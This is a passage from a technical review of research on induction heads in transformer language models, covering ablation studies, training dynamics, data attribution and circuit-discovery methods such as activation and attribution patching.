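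Ablation clearly separated the two routes in Llama-2-7b. Removing its concept-level heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When its token-level heads were removed instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy lists of ordinary English words in either case, since both routes work for them. With the top 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy verbatim. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token-level heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

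Another experiment suggests that concept-level heads carry meanings rather than particular words. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs into a prompt asking the model to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese, it produced the Chinese word for "child".

These results support the idea that large models copy by similarity, but they are evidence against the idea that the heads that copy random tokens do most of this copying. The heads for the two kinds of copying are not fully separate, since the third-ranked token-level head in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words. Still, a search that scores heads only on random tokens would miss many of the heads that models use for translation.

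### Copying a sequence and learning a task

The phrase "in-context learning" has two meanings, and the evidence for induction heads differs between them. Olsson and colleagues use it to mean the fall in a model's loss as it reads further into a text. Many other researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives examples of a task and the model must do the same task on a new case. For example, the answer to "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" is Cairo, which the model cannot copy from the prompt because it doesn't appear there.

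In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scores highly if this makes the correct answer more likely. Unlike the induction score, this method requires correct answers and altered prompts.

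One study took the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score in each of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. The scores are still related, since the typical function-vector head in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

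This relationship affects the ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. When they repeated the test with the top function-vector heads left in place, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

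The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for where they attend. Testing on tasks that weren't used in the selection reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Leaving the top function-vector heads in place also keeps any of them that do both jobs. The result shows that large models can do without heads that only copy, but induction may still contribute in heads that do both.

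The order was reversed for $\Delta$. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered $\Delta$ more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in new three-billion-parameter models, where function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for $\Delta$.

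Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain the split. When they removed 9 percent of heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while that from losing induction heads kept growing. Yet in the standard model, losing function-vector heads still did more damage, even at late tokens.

These findings are compatible because $\Delta$ is a difference between losses. For example, if removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.5 at both token 50 and token 500, $\Delta$ doesn't change. If removing another group raises the loss by 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, $\Delta$ falls by 0.2, even though the first group matters more at both positions. A large effect on $\Delta$ therefore shows that a head becomes more useful as the text goes on, but other heads may matter more for prediction.

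The balance also depends on how a model is built. Kapl and colleagues tested one model that gained depth during training by duplicating layers and another that ran the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, even for few-shot tasks, although function-vector heads still mattered more for those tasks.

Other ablations give induction heads a larger role. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of three sizes and removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer, with at least one head per layer. They then tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. For models trained only on natural text, performance changed as follows:

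| Model size | Induction heads removed | Equally many random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

The apparent gain from removing random heads in the smallest model suggests that the measurement is noisy there, but the direction of the effect is the same at all three sizes. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, so heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads could account for much of the loss. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, who also saw damage before they added that control.

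Induction heads matter most when the task is to continue a repeating pattern. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using sequences of blocks such as `a b c`, `b c a` and `c b a`, repeated in random order. Because `c` comes before `b` in one block and before `a` in another, a model has to work out which block it is in before it can copy the right continuation.

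The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds had little effect, so zeroing alone cannot explain the result.

Saanum and colleagues also found that some induction heads in later layers learn over the course of the prompt to attend to the continuation from the right kind of block. These heads depend on others that carry information about the preceding tokens. When they removed one previous-token head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current token earlier in the prompt, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one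 from the right context.

So induction heads can do more than look up the last match. But in these sequences the answer always appears in the prompt, and Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit could learn abstract relationships from a few examples. The original claim is well supported for repeated patterns, but for few-shot tasks in models above a billion parameters, the evidence favours function-vector heads as the main mechanism.

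### Whether induction heads help other heads to form

Heads that contribute little to few-shot tasks in a finished model might still have been necessary during training. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head showed the reverse change.

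Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider another explanation, that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls as its attention spreads to other uses. They present the first explanation as a conjecture because ablating heads in a finished model cannot show whether an earlier stage was necessary.

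Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by training a one-billion-parameter model with a modified loss. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7 percent of the data, but it was not trained to predict them.

Copying accuracy on repeated random sequences ended up 66 percent lower than in a normally trained model, and only one of the 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with 12 in the normal model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so the reduced training signal was not the cause.

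The altered model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for new answers rather than copied ones, it averaged 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6 percent. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues ruled that out, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the normal one 15.1 percent, which suggests that part of the normal model's accuracy had come from copying. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and mattered for these tasks.

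This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires a sudden burst of induction heads first. A little induction could still be enough to serve as a stepping stone, because the altered model kept about a third of its copying accuracy. Stricter training that also left out repetitions of similar tokens cut copying accuracy by 89 percent. With copied answers ruled out, the resulting model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they clearly differed. However, accuracy was low in all these models, so harder tasks might depend on induction in ways the experiment could not detect.

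Şahin and colleagues also recalculated $\Delta$ using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On those texts, the normally trained model showed no sudden rise in $\Delta$, and its $\Delta$ did not differ significantly from that of the altered model. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues found therefore seems to mark mainly the point at which a model learns to copy.

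## How training builds the circuit, and which data it needs

Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots of models during training and saw induction heads appear abruptly, but snapshots cannot show why the heads don't form earlier. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by changing a small model's computation as it trained.

### Holding part of the computation fixed

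Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. For example, the right answer for A 0 B 1 A is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorise which label belongs to which character. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP blocks.

At first the model learned only that the answer must be one of the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for a long time and then rose quickly to 99.99 percent, as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label.

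Singh and colleagues used a procedure they call clamping to find out which steps caused the delay. They replaced the result of one or more steps with the ideal result throughout training and let the model learn the rest. To clamp matching, for example, they made an induction head put all its attention on the correct label, so the model only had to learn to copy it. If the loss then falls smoothly from the start, what remains is probably a single piece. If the loss still stalls before dropping, what remains contains pieces that depend on each other.

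They ran these tests with only one head active in the second layer:

| Steps held at their ideal result | What the model still had to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attending to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
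| The previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Copying | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

The results point to three subcircuits: the previous-token head, query-key matching, and copying the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

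A toy model shows why three parts that each learn smoothly can produce a sudden drop together. Singh and colleagues multiply three vectors, but three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ show the same effect. Suppose that training has to bring their product to 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, $bc$ is only 0.01, so $a$ hardly changes, and neither do $b$ and $c$. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 units to reach 0.73. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units, and its error shrinks by the same fraction in every unit. Similarly, a better match in the transformer reduces the loss very little until the model can also copy what it has matched.

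Clamping during training gives a different result from inserting ideal values into saved snapshots of an ordinary run. In the snapshots, copying also seems to form suddenly, because in an ordinary run it has to develop alongside the other two parts.

How long each subcircuit takes to learn also depends on a different property of the data. Singh and colleagues found that using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the full circuit. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but did not test this.

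### Why several heads learn the same thing

One induction head is enough for this task, but the full model developed several. When the researchers switched off all but one of the second-layer heads from the start of training, the model still learned the task, only more slowly, whichever head they left on. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning without adding an ability that the finished model needs.

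This redundancy can mislead anyone who ablates heads one at a time. The model reached about 98 percent accuracy with only its strongest induction head, and about the same without that head, because the weaker heads together made up for its absence. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and they could also partly replace each other because several of them fed the same induction heads.

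Another experiment suggests that retrained models differ internally. Singh and colleagues took a trained first layer from one run and trained a new second layer on top of it. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same seed than when the first layer came from a different one. Every seed had produced previous-token heads, but heads from different seeds apparently wrote the previous token into different directions of the residual stream.

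### A theory with three moving parts

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified a similar task enough to prove how training proceeds. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs and then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. If items are vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$.

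Their first theorem states that training can move these weights in only 19 directions, however large $D$ is. It assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. The limit comes mainly from the last assumption. Rotating all the item vectors leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Very few matrices have this property, and the ones that have it express general rules, such as "match identical items", instead of facts about one item.

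In experiments with ordinary random batches, only three of the 19 directions grew large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ matches the final item against the items that the first layer has retrieved.
- $\gamma$ outputs the label that the second layer has retrieved.

These are the same three functions that Singh and colleagues had isolated by clamping. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three directions change, the circuit formed slightly sooner than before, so it can form without changes in the other 16.

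The three parts develop in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. Before training, the attention layers return an average of everything in the context. That average includes the correct label, so $\gamma$ can lower the loss a little by passing it on. $\beta$ can then improve the average. An untrained first layer also returns averages, and each item has its largest share in the average at its own label, because later labels average over more tokens. This weak signal is enough for $\beta$ to start matching. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ receives a strong gradient and grows quickly.

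The traces get fainter as the context gets longer, which leads to the result on timing. If $T$ is the time at which each part passes half strength, then for large $N$

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the induction head take about four times as long to appear, and simulations agreed. The proof needs further assumptions, including that only the three directions can change, that all input vectors are perpendicular, and that the question always concerns the last pair. It explains how a longer context can slow learning, but it does not predict the timing in a language model.

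### A task with nothing to memorise

A model can sometimes solve a labelling or copying task by a shortcut, for instance if a small fixed set of tokens always triggers the lookup. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, designed a benchmark to rule this out. The context consists of $T$ random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, all from the same normal distribution. A random position $t_0$ is the hidden match. The query $e$ and the target $v$ are

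$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

where $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. Nothing about the matching vector itself gives it away, since it differs from the others only in being correlated with the query. The model has to find it and return a version of the vector that follows.

When transformers were trained on this task, the loss plateaued for a long time and then dropped sharply, and previous-token and induction heads formed during the drop. Gonon and colleagues tested depths from 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed or prevented the drop, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head.

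The heads were also reusable. After training a model on random vectors, the researchers froze its attention layers and retrained only its input and output layers on handwritten characters. The retrained model reached 90 percent accuracy with at most a third of the compute needed to train a new model. Several types of sequence model without attention, matched for size and compute, had a much higher loss on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

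The paper also analyses how attention becomes concentrated on a single position. For this, Gonon and colleagues fix the previous-token head and train only the matrix $W$ that compares the query with earlier vectors. The margin of the correct match over a wrong position $t$ is the difference between their scores:

$$(e_{t_0} - e_t)^\top W e$$

Softmax never gives a position all the attention, so on typical data of this kind a larger $W$ can always reduce the error further. The theorem applies only to runs whose error goes to zero and that meet several technical conditions. In these runs, $W$ keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction approaches the one with the largest worst-case margin for its size. In some experiments, the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted directions was still only 0.8 to 0.95 when training ended. Because the previous-token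 head is in place from the start, the theorem describes how attention to a match sharpens but doesn't explain why the loss drops suddenly.

### Competition between circuits

Language models can often predict the next token from memory, without looking anything up in the text. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to tasks where memory and induction compete. Their tasks include recalling pairs, matching longer sequences and following several hops. For each task, they construct a small set of directions and prove that weights that start within it stay there during training. They do not prove that weights that start outside it will enter it, but training moved the weights closer in their experiments.

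A model with two layers and one head per layer has 28 such directions, and four of them grow large. Three of these form the induction circuit. The fourth stores fixed associations, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

The stored associations develop first, because they need only one part. They then slow the induction circuit, since a query that memory already answers no longer contributes a gradient. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the other queries for which the usual association is wrong. Once memory is fully developed, the induction circuit receives about this fraction of its original gradient:

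$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

If both shares are 10 percent, the fraction is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Rare names and words with varying continuations therefore speed up the learning of induction. Repetition within a text also helps, because the gradient for induction is about $b$ times as large when the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context.

Induction circuits can also compete with each other. A model with three layers and one head per layer can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. In experiments by Musat and colleagues, the starting weights determined which one formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed only if a component of the circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started out strong, apparently because that component held back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. So even with three heads, it is difficult to predict from the starting weights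 which circuit will form.

Researchers can use the same directions to find a circuit in a trained model. Musat and colleagues trained deeper attention-only models on the two-hop task, which chains two lookups. Each direction stands for an elementary action, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token that an earlier head retrieved. The team projected the weights onto these directions, which rewrote every layer as a weighted sum of actions and discarded the rest. They then pruned the actions that the model could lose without performing worse, leaving the ones that make up the circuit.

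They recovered two different two-hop circuits this way. Both contained a few actions that were not strictly necessary but slightly raised accuracy by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens. A search that keeps or removes whole heads could not have separated these actions from the main steps.

The method needs no counterfactual prompts, but it is not label-free. Pruning requires the correct answers, and the list of possible actions comes from a description of the task's structure. Nobody has such a description for ordinary text. The tested models also had only one head per layer.

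### Predicting when the heads appear

In language models, longer contexts can bring induction heads forward, contrary to what the theory of Muşat and colleagues might suggest. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of web text and recorded when the best prefix-matching score began its steep rise. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters. With $B$ sequences per update and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of updates before the rise is about

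$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length cuts updates by 35 percent but raises tokens by 30 percent. Whether a longer context speeds up or slows down induction therefore depends partly on whether training is measured in updates or tokens.

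Other effects of context length account for the rest of the disagreement. In the theory, each update already averages over all possible data, so extra pairs only add distractors. In real training, a longer sequence also puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues use these effects to explain why an earlier study of a recall task found that longer contexts delayed the heads.

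The formula holds for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect on the timing. Repeating six of the settings with three seeds gave similar times. Predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts are a number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so they would rise together even if the predicted number of updates were only roughly right.

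Induction heads that form earlier do not always lead to a lower final loss. With 1,024-token sequences and a fixed amount of text, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss was lowest at 64 sequences per batch and rose above that size.

### Which repetitions matter

No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. To test whether a lack of repetition was responsible, Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and sequence length fixed and varied how many sequences contained a repeated pair. More repetition did not change when the heads began to form, but it made them develop faster afterwards.

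They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that are the second A in a pattern A B … A. Reliability is the share of those As that are followed by B. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, controlling both properties, and trained 60 models on it.

Reliability mattered more. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although B completes the pattern at 9 percent of positions in both cases. This makes sense, because copying B lowers the loss only if B is likely to come next. The fitted boundary, where the prefix-matching score reaches one half, is

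$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the required reliability is about 0.37. At a frequency of 0.01 it is about 0.89.

Repetition was still not sufficient. In fully artificial data, where each new token was otherwise independent of the one before, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial induction in some of these models. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only if the data shared two more properties with natural language: a few very common tokens and many rare ones, and groups of tokens that behave alike, as nouns or verbs do.

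### Tracing a head to its training texts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate which individual training texts strengthen a particular head. Unlike susceptibility, which measures how a component's loss responds when the data distribution shifts slightly, their score concerns how the head forms. It is an influence function, an estimate of what would change if one text $z$ counted slightly more in training:

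$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's weights and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the text. The researchers approximate $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the estimated shift in the weights, and multiplying it by the gradient of $f$ gives the resulting change in behaviour. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head raises the logit of the correct token in artificial repeated sequences. Tracing the head therefore requires a named behaviour and correct answers, even though the training texts need no labels.

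Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They kept the seeds and data order the same and changed only how they treated the most influential texts, which made up at most about a tenth of those they had scored. The chosen head formed more slowly when they excluded these texts from the updates and faster when they repeated them. Excluding or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect. Repeating texts matched for short repeated phrases and subject area helped less than repeating the influential texts, so the scores capture more than the presence of repeated pairs.

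Many of the most influential texts were XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows or strings of repeated nonsense. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10 percent of texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. But no small set of texts was necessary. The induction score kept rising even when the researchers excluded 95 percent of the texts during the critical period, and models with altered data eventually reached similar scores. The influential texts were spread evenly through training, which fits the idea that a sudden change can result from steady learning of several dependent parts.

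Patterns found in the smallest model's most influential texts also helped the larger models. Chen and colleagues had another language model describe these patterns and write programs to generate texts with similar ones. Adding the generated texts raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent in all four model sizes by the end of the test period. In the largest model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 with patterns derived from that model's own influential texts.

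In these experiments, in-context learning, measured as how much the loss drops later in a text, increased and decreased with the induction score. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, but they acknowledge that both could have a hidden common cause. Highly repetitive texts may well be such a cause, because they could also teach a model to exploit repetition in other ways.

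The smallest and largest models differed in how their other heads reacted. In the smallest, with 14 million parameters and 24 heads, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1. Most scores moved in the same direction, and the induction heads kept their function. In the largest, with 160 million parameters and 144 heads, some heads became weaker while others became stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and that head stopped acting as an induction head.

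Chen and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary observation, that a function can move from one head to another in larger models. If they are right, someone tracking a single head may conclude that induction has disappeared when it has only moved. Each comparison used the same seed, so changing the data was enough to cause the move.

### Carrying the circuit into a new training run

Some developers train a model briefly on a small, often artificial data set before its main training. This step, called pre-pretraining, can reduce the amount of text the model needs afterwards. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined what such a model keeps if it has to start again with a new vocabulary. They used models with 127 million parameters and 144 heads. After the first phase, they discarded the tokenizer, the token vectors and the output layer, kept everything in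 between, and continued training on different English text.

After 10 million words of main training, the best models pre-pretrained on English had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) 45 percent lower than models that started from random weights. The reduction was 37 percent for Turkish, 35 percent for German, 20 percent for English with every word replaced by its part of speech, and 11 percent for an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets. All of these except the bracket language had produced induction heads during pre-pretraining. Models pre-pretrained on only a million words of a natural language did worse than models that started from random weights at most of the later stages.

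The surviving circuit also determined where induction heads formed. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random starting weights three times, with new token vectors, a new tokenizer and a new data order each time, the three models had no induction head in common. When they started from a model pre-pretrained on English, only four heads ever qualified as induction heads. Three of them qualified in every run, and those three were the ones that had formed during pre-pretraining.

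To test whether the circuit caused the benefit, the researchers copied parts of the English model into a model with random weights. They also replaced the same parts of the English model with random weights. The table gives the share of the full benefit after 30 million words of main training.

| Parts | Only these copied | Only these replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
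| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |

The six heads transfer poorly without the first layer because one of the previous-token heads relies on a nearly constant vector that the layer's MLP block writes at every position. The head uses this vector to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. Setting the MLP block's output to zero reduced the head's attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03, but replacing the output with its mean left the attention intact. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the head needs information about the particular text.

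Fittschen and colleagues then built the circuit by hand. They measured how strongly its parts act in the English model and wrote new weights with similar properties into the same heads of a model with random weights, without copying the original weights. After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5 with the hand-built circuit, 70.9 with the full English model and 88.4 with random weights. The early benefit therefore does not require stored knowledge of English.

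Most of the advantage also disappeared once randomly initialized models formed their own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, pre-pretraining on English lowered perplexity by less than 1 percent. The best bracket-language model, which had started without an induction circuit, still had 3 percent lower perplexity than the randomly initialized models, for reasons the study does not identify.

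## Finding circuits with labels: activation and attribution patching

Fittschen and colleagues could copy an induction circuit into a new model because they knew which heads belonged to it. For most behaviours, nobody knows which heads are involved, so researchers have to search for them. The standard methods rely on counterfactual prompts.

### Patching one induction prompt

Activation patching replaces a single activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. For example, the model should predict B after the clean prompt A B C A, and D after the counterfactual prompt A D C A. A researcher chooses a metric, such as B's logit minus D's logit, and records every activation on both prompts. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt, replacing one component's output with its recorded value from the counterfactual prompt. If the metric is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the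 counterfactual, and patching an induction head lowers it to −3, that head carries most of the information about which token to predict.

Patching with this pair of prompts would miss the previous-token head. At the second position, that head records that the previous token was A in both prompts, so swapping its output there changes nothing. The counterfactual X B C A would reveal it, because the head would then record X, the final A would have no match, and B's logit would fall. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, accordingly says that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

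Patching also works in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into the counterfactual run. This tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas putting a counterfactual activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

### Pruning edge by edge

A researcher tests an edge of a circuit by replacing what one component sends to another and leaving everything else it sends unchanged. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this test.

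ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge at a time with its counterfactual value. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model, which is zero when the two agree exactly. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently. With $\tau = 0.05$, for example, it removes an edge that raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, then measures the next edge's increase from 0.12.

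Because removals are permanent, the result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing the first does not hurt performance, but the task then requires the second. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model of this kind, and ACDC kept only one of the two heads.

The KL divergence doesn't require correct answers, since it compares the reduced model's predictions with the original's. ACDC still needs prompts that show the behaviour, a counterfactual for each prompt, and a chosen position at which to compare predictions.

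### Estimating every patch at once

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between its counterfactual and clean values. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of the patch:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

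$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient of the metric times the change in activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to edges by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

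The estimate is poor when the metric barely responds to small changes but responds strongly to large ones, as with the induction head in the earlier worked example. That head gave B's position a score of 6, which produced an attention weight of 0.946 and raised B's logit by about 3.8. Patching the previous-token head with its output on X B C A removes the match, so the score falls to 0 and the weight to 0.042. The induction head then adds only about 0.2 to B's logit, making the true effect of the patch −3.62.

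The gradient at a score of 6 is only 0.205, because attention is already close to its maximum. Multiplying it by the change of −6 gives an estimate of −1.23, about a third of the true effect. A head with a more decisive match is even easier to miss:

| Effect on B's logit | Score falls from 6 to 0 | Score falls from 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −3.62 | −3.83 |
| Attribution patching | −1.23 | −0.04 |
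| Attribution patching with the second-order term | −4.52 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −3.64 | −3.86 |

Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean and counterfactual values. In the first column, those points are scores of 5.4, 4.2, 3.0, 1.8 and 0.6. The gradient is steepest near 3, so measuring it only at 6 misses the steep part.

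The KL divergence causes a different kind of flatness. It is zero when nothing has been patched and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use metrics such as the logit difference, which require someone to name the right and wrong answers, so their version of the faster method needs more supervision than ACDC.

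For one batch of prompt pairs on GPT-2 small, the methods need roughly this many runs:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge, or ACDC | About 32,900 forward |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients between the two inputs, 5 steps | About 5 forward and 5 backward |
| Integrated gradients layer by layer, 5 steps | About 60 forward and 60 backward |

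### How accurate the estimates are

Syed and colleagues compared the estimated effects of edges with the true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance and were typically about double the true effects. Attribution patching can therefore overestimate or underestimate an effect, depending on how the metric curves between the two activations.

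Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. On the Mary-and-John name task, which Li and Janson also used, the result was 18 percent in GPT-2 and 20 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

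They correct for this by adding the second-order term, which requires one more backward pass per component. A single correction can overshoot, as in the first column of the example, and it raised the error on the name task in Pythia-410M from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to about 3 percent in GPT-2 and 4 percent in Llama. Integrated gradients did about as well in GPT-2, but applying them to each head separately in Llama would have taken about 25 days per task on one GPU.

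The correction helped much less on factual prompts, where the error in Llama fell only from 53 to 49 percent. Attribution patching is still useful for shortlisting edges. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes it as common practice to rank edges by estimated effect and then confirm the top ones by actual patching or ablation.

Adding up an edge's scores over a whole prompt causes another error, because the edge can help at one position and hurt at another, and these scores cancel. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the name task with and without this cancellation. The two lists of the top 1 percent differed in 17 percent of their edges, compared with 4 percent when they changed only the sample of prompts.

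### Early tests against circuits found by hand

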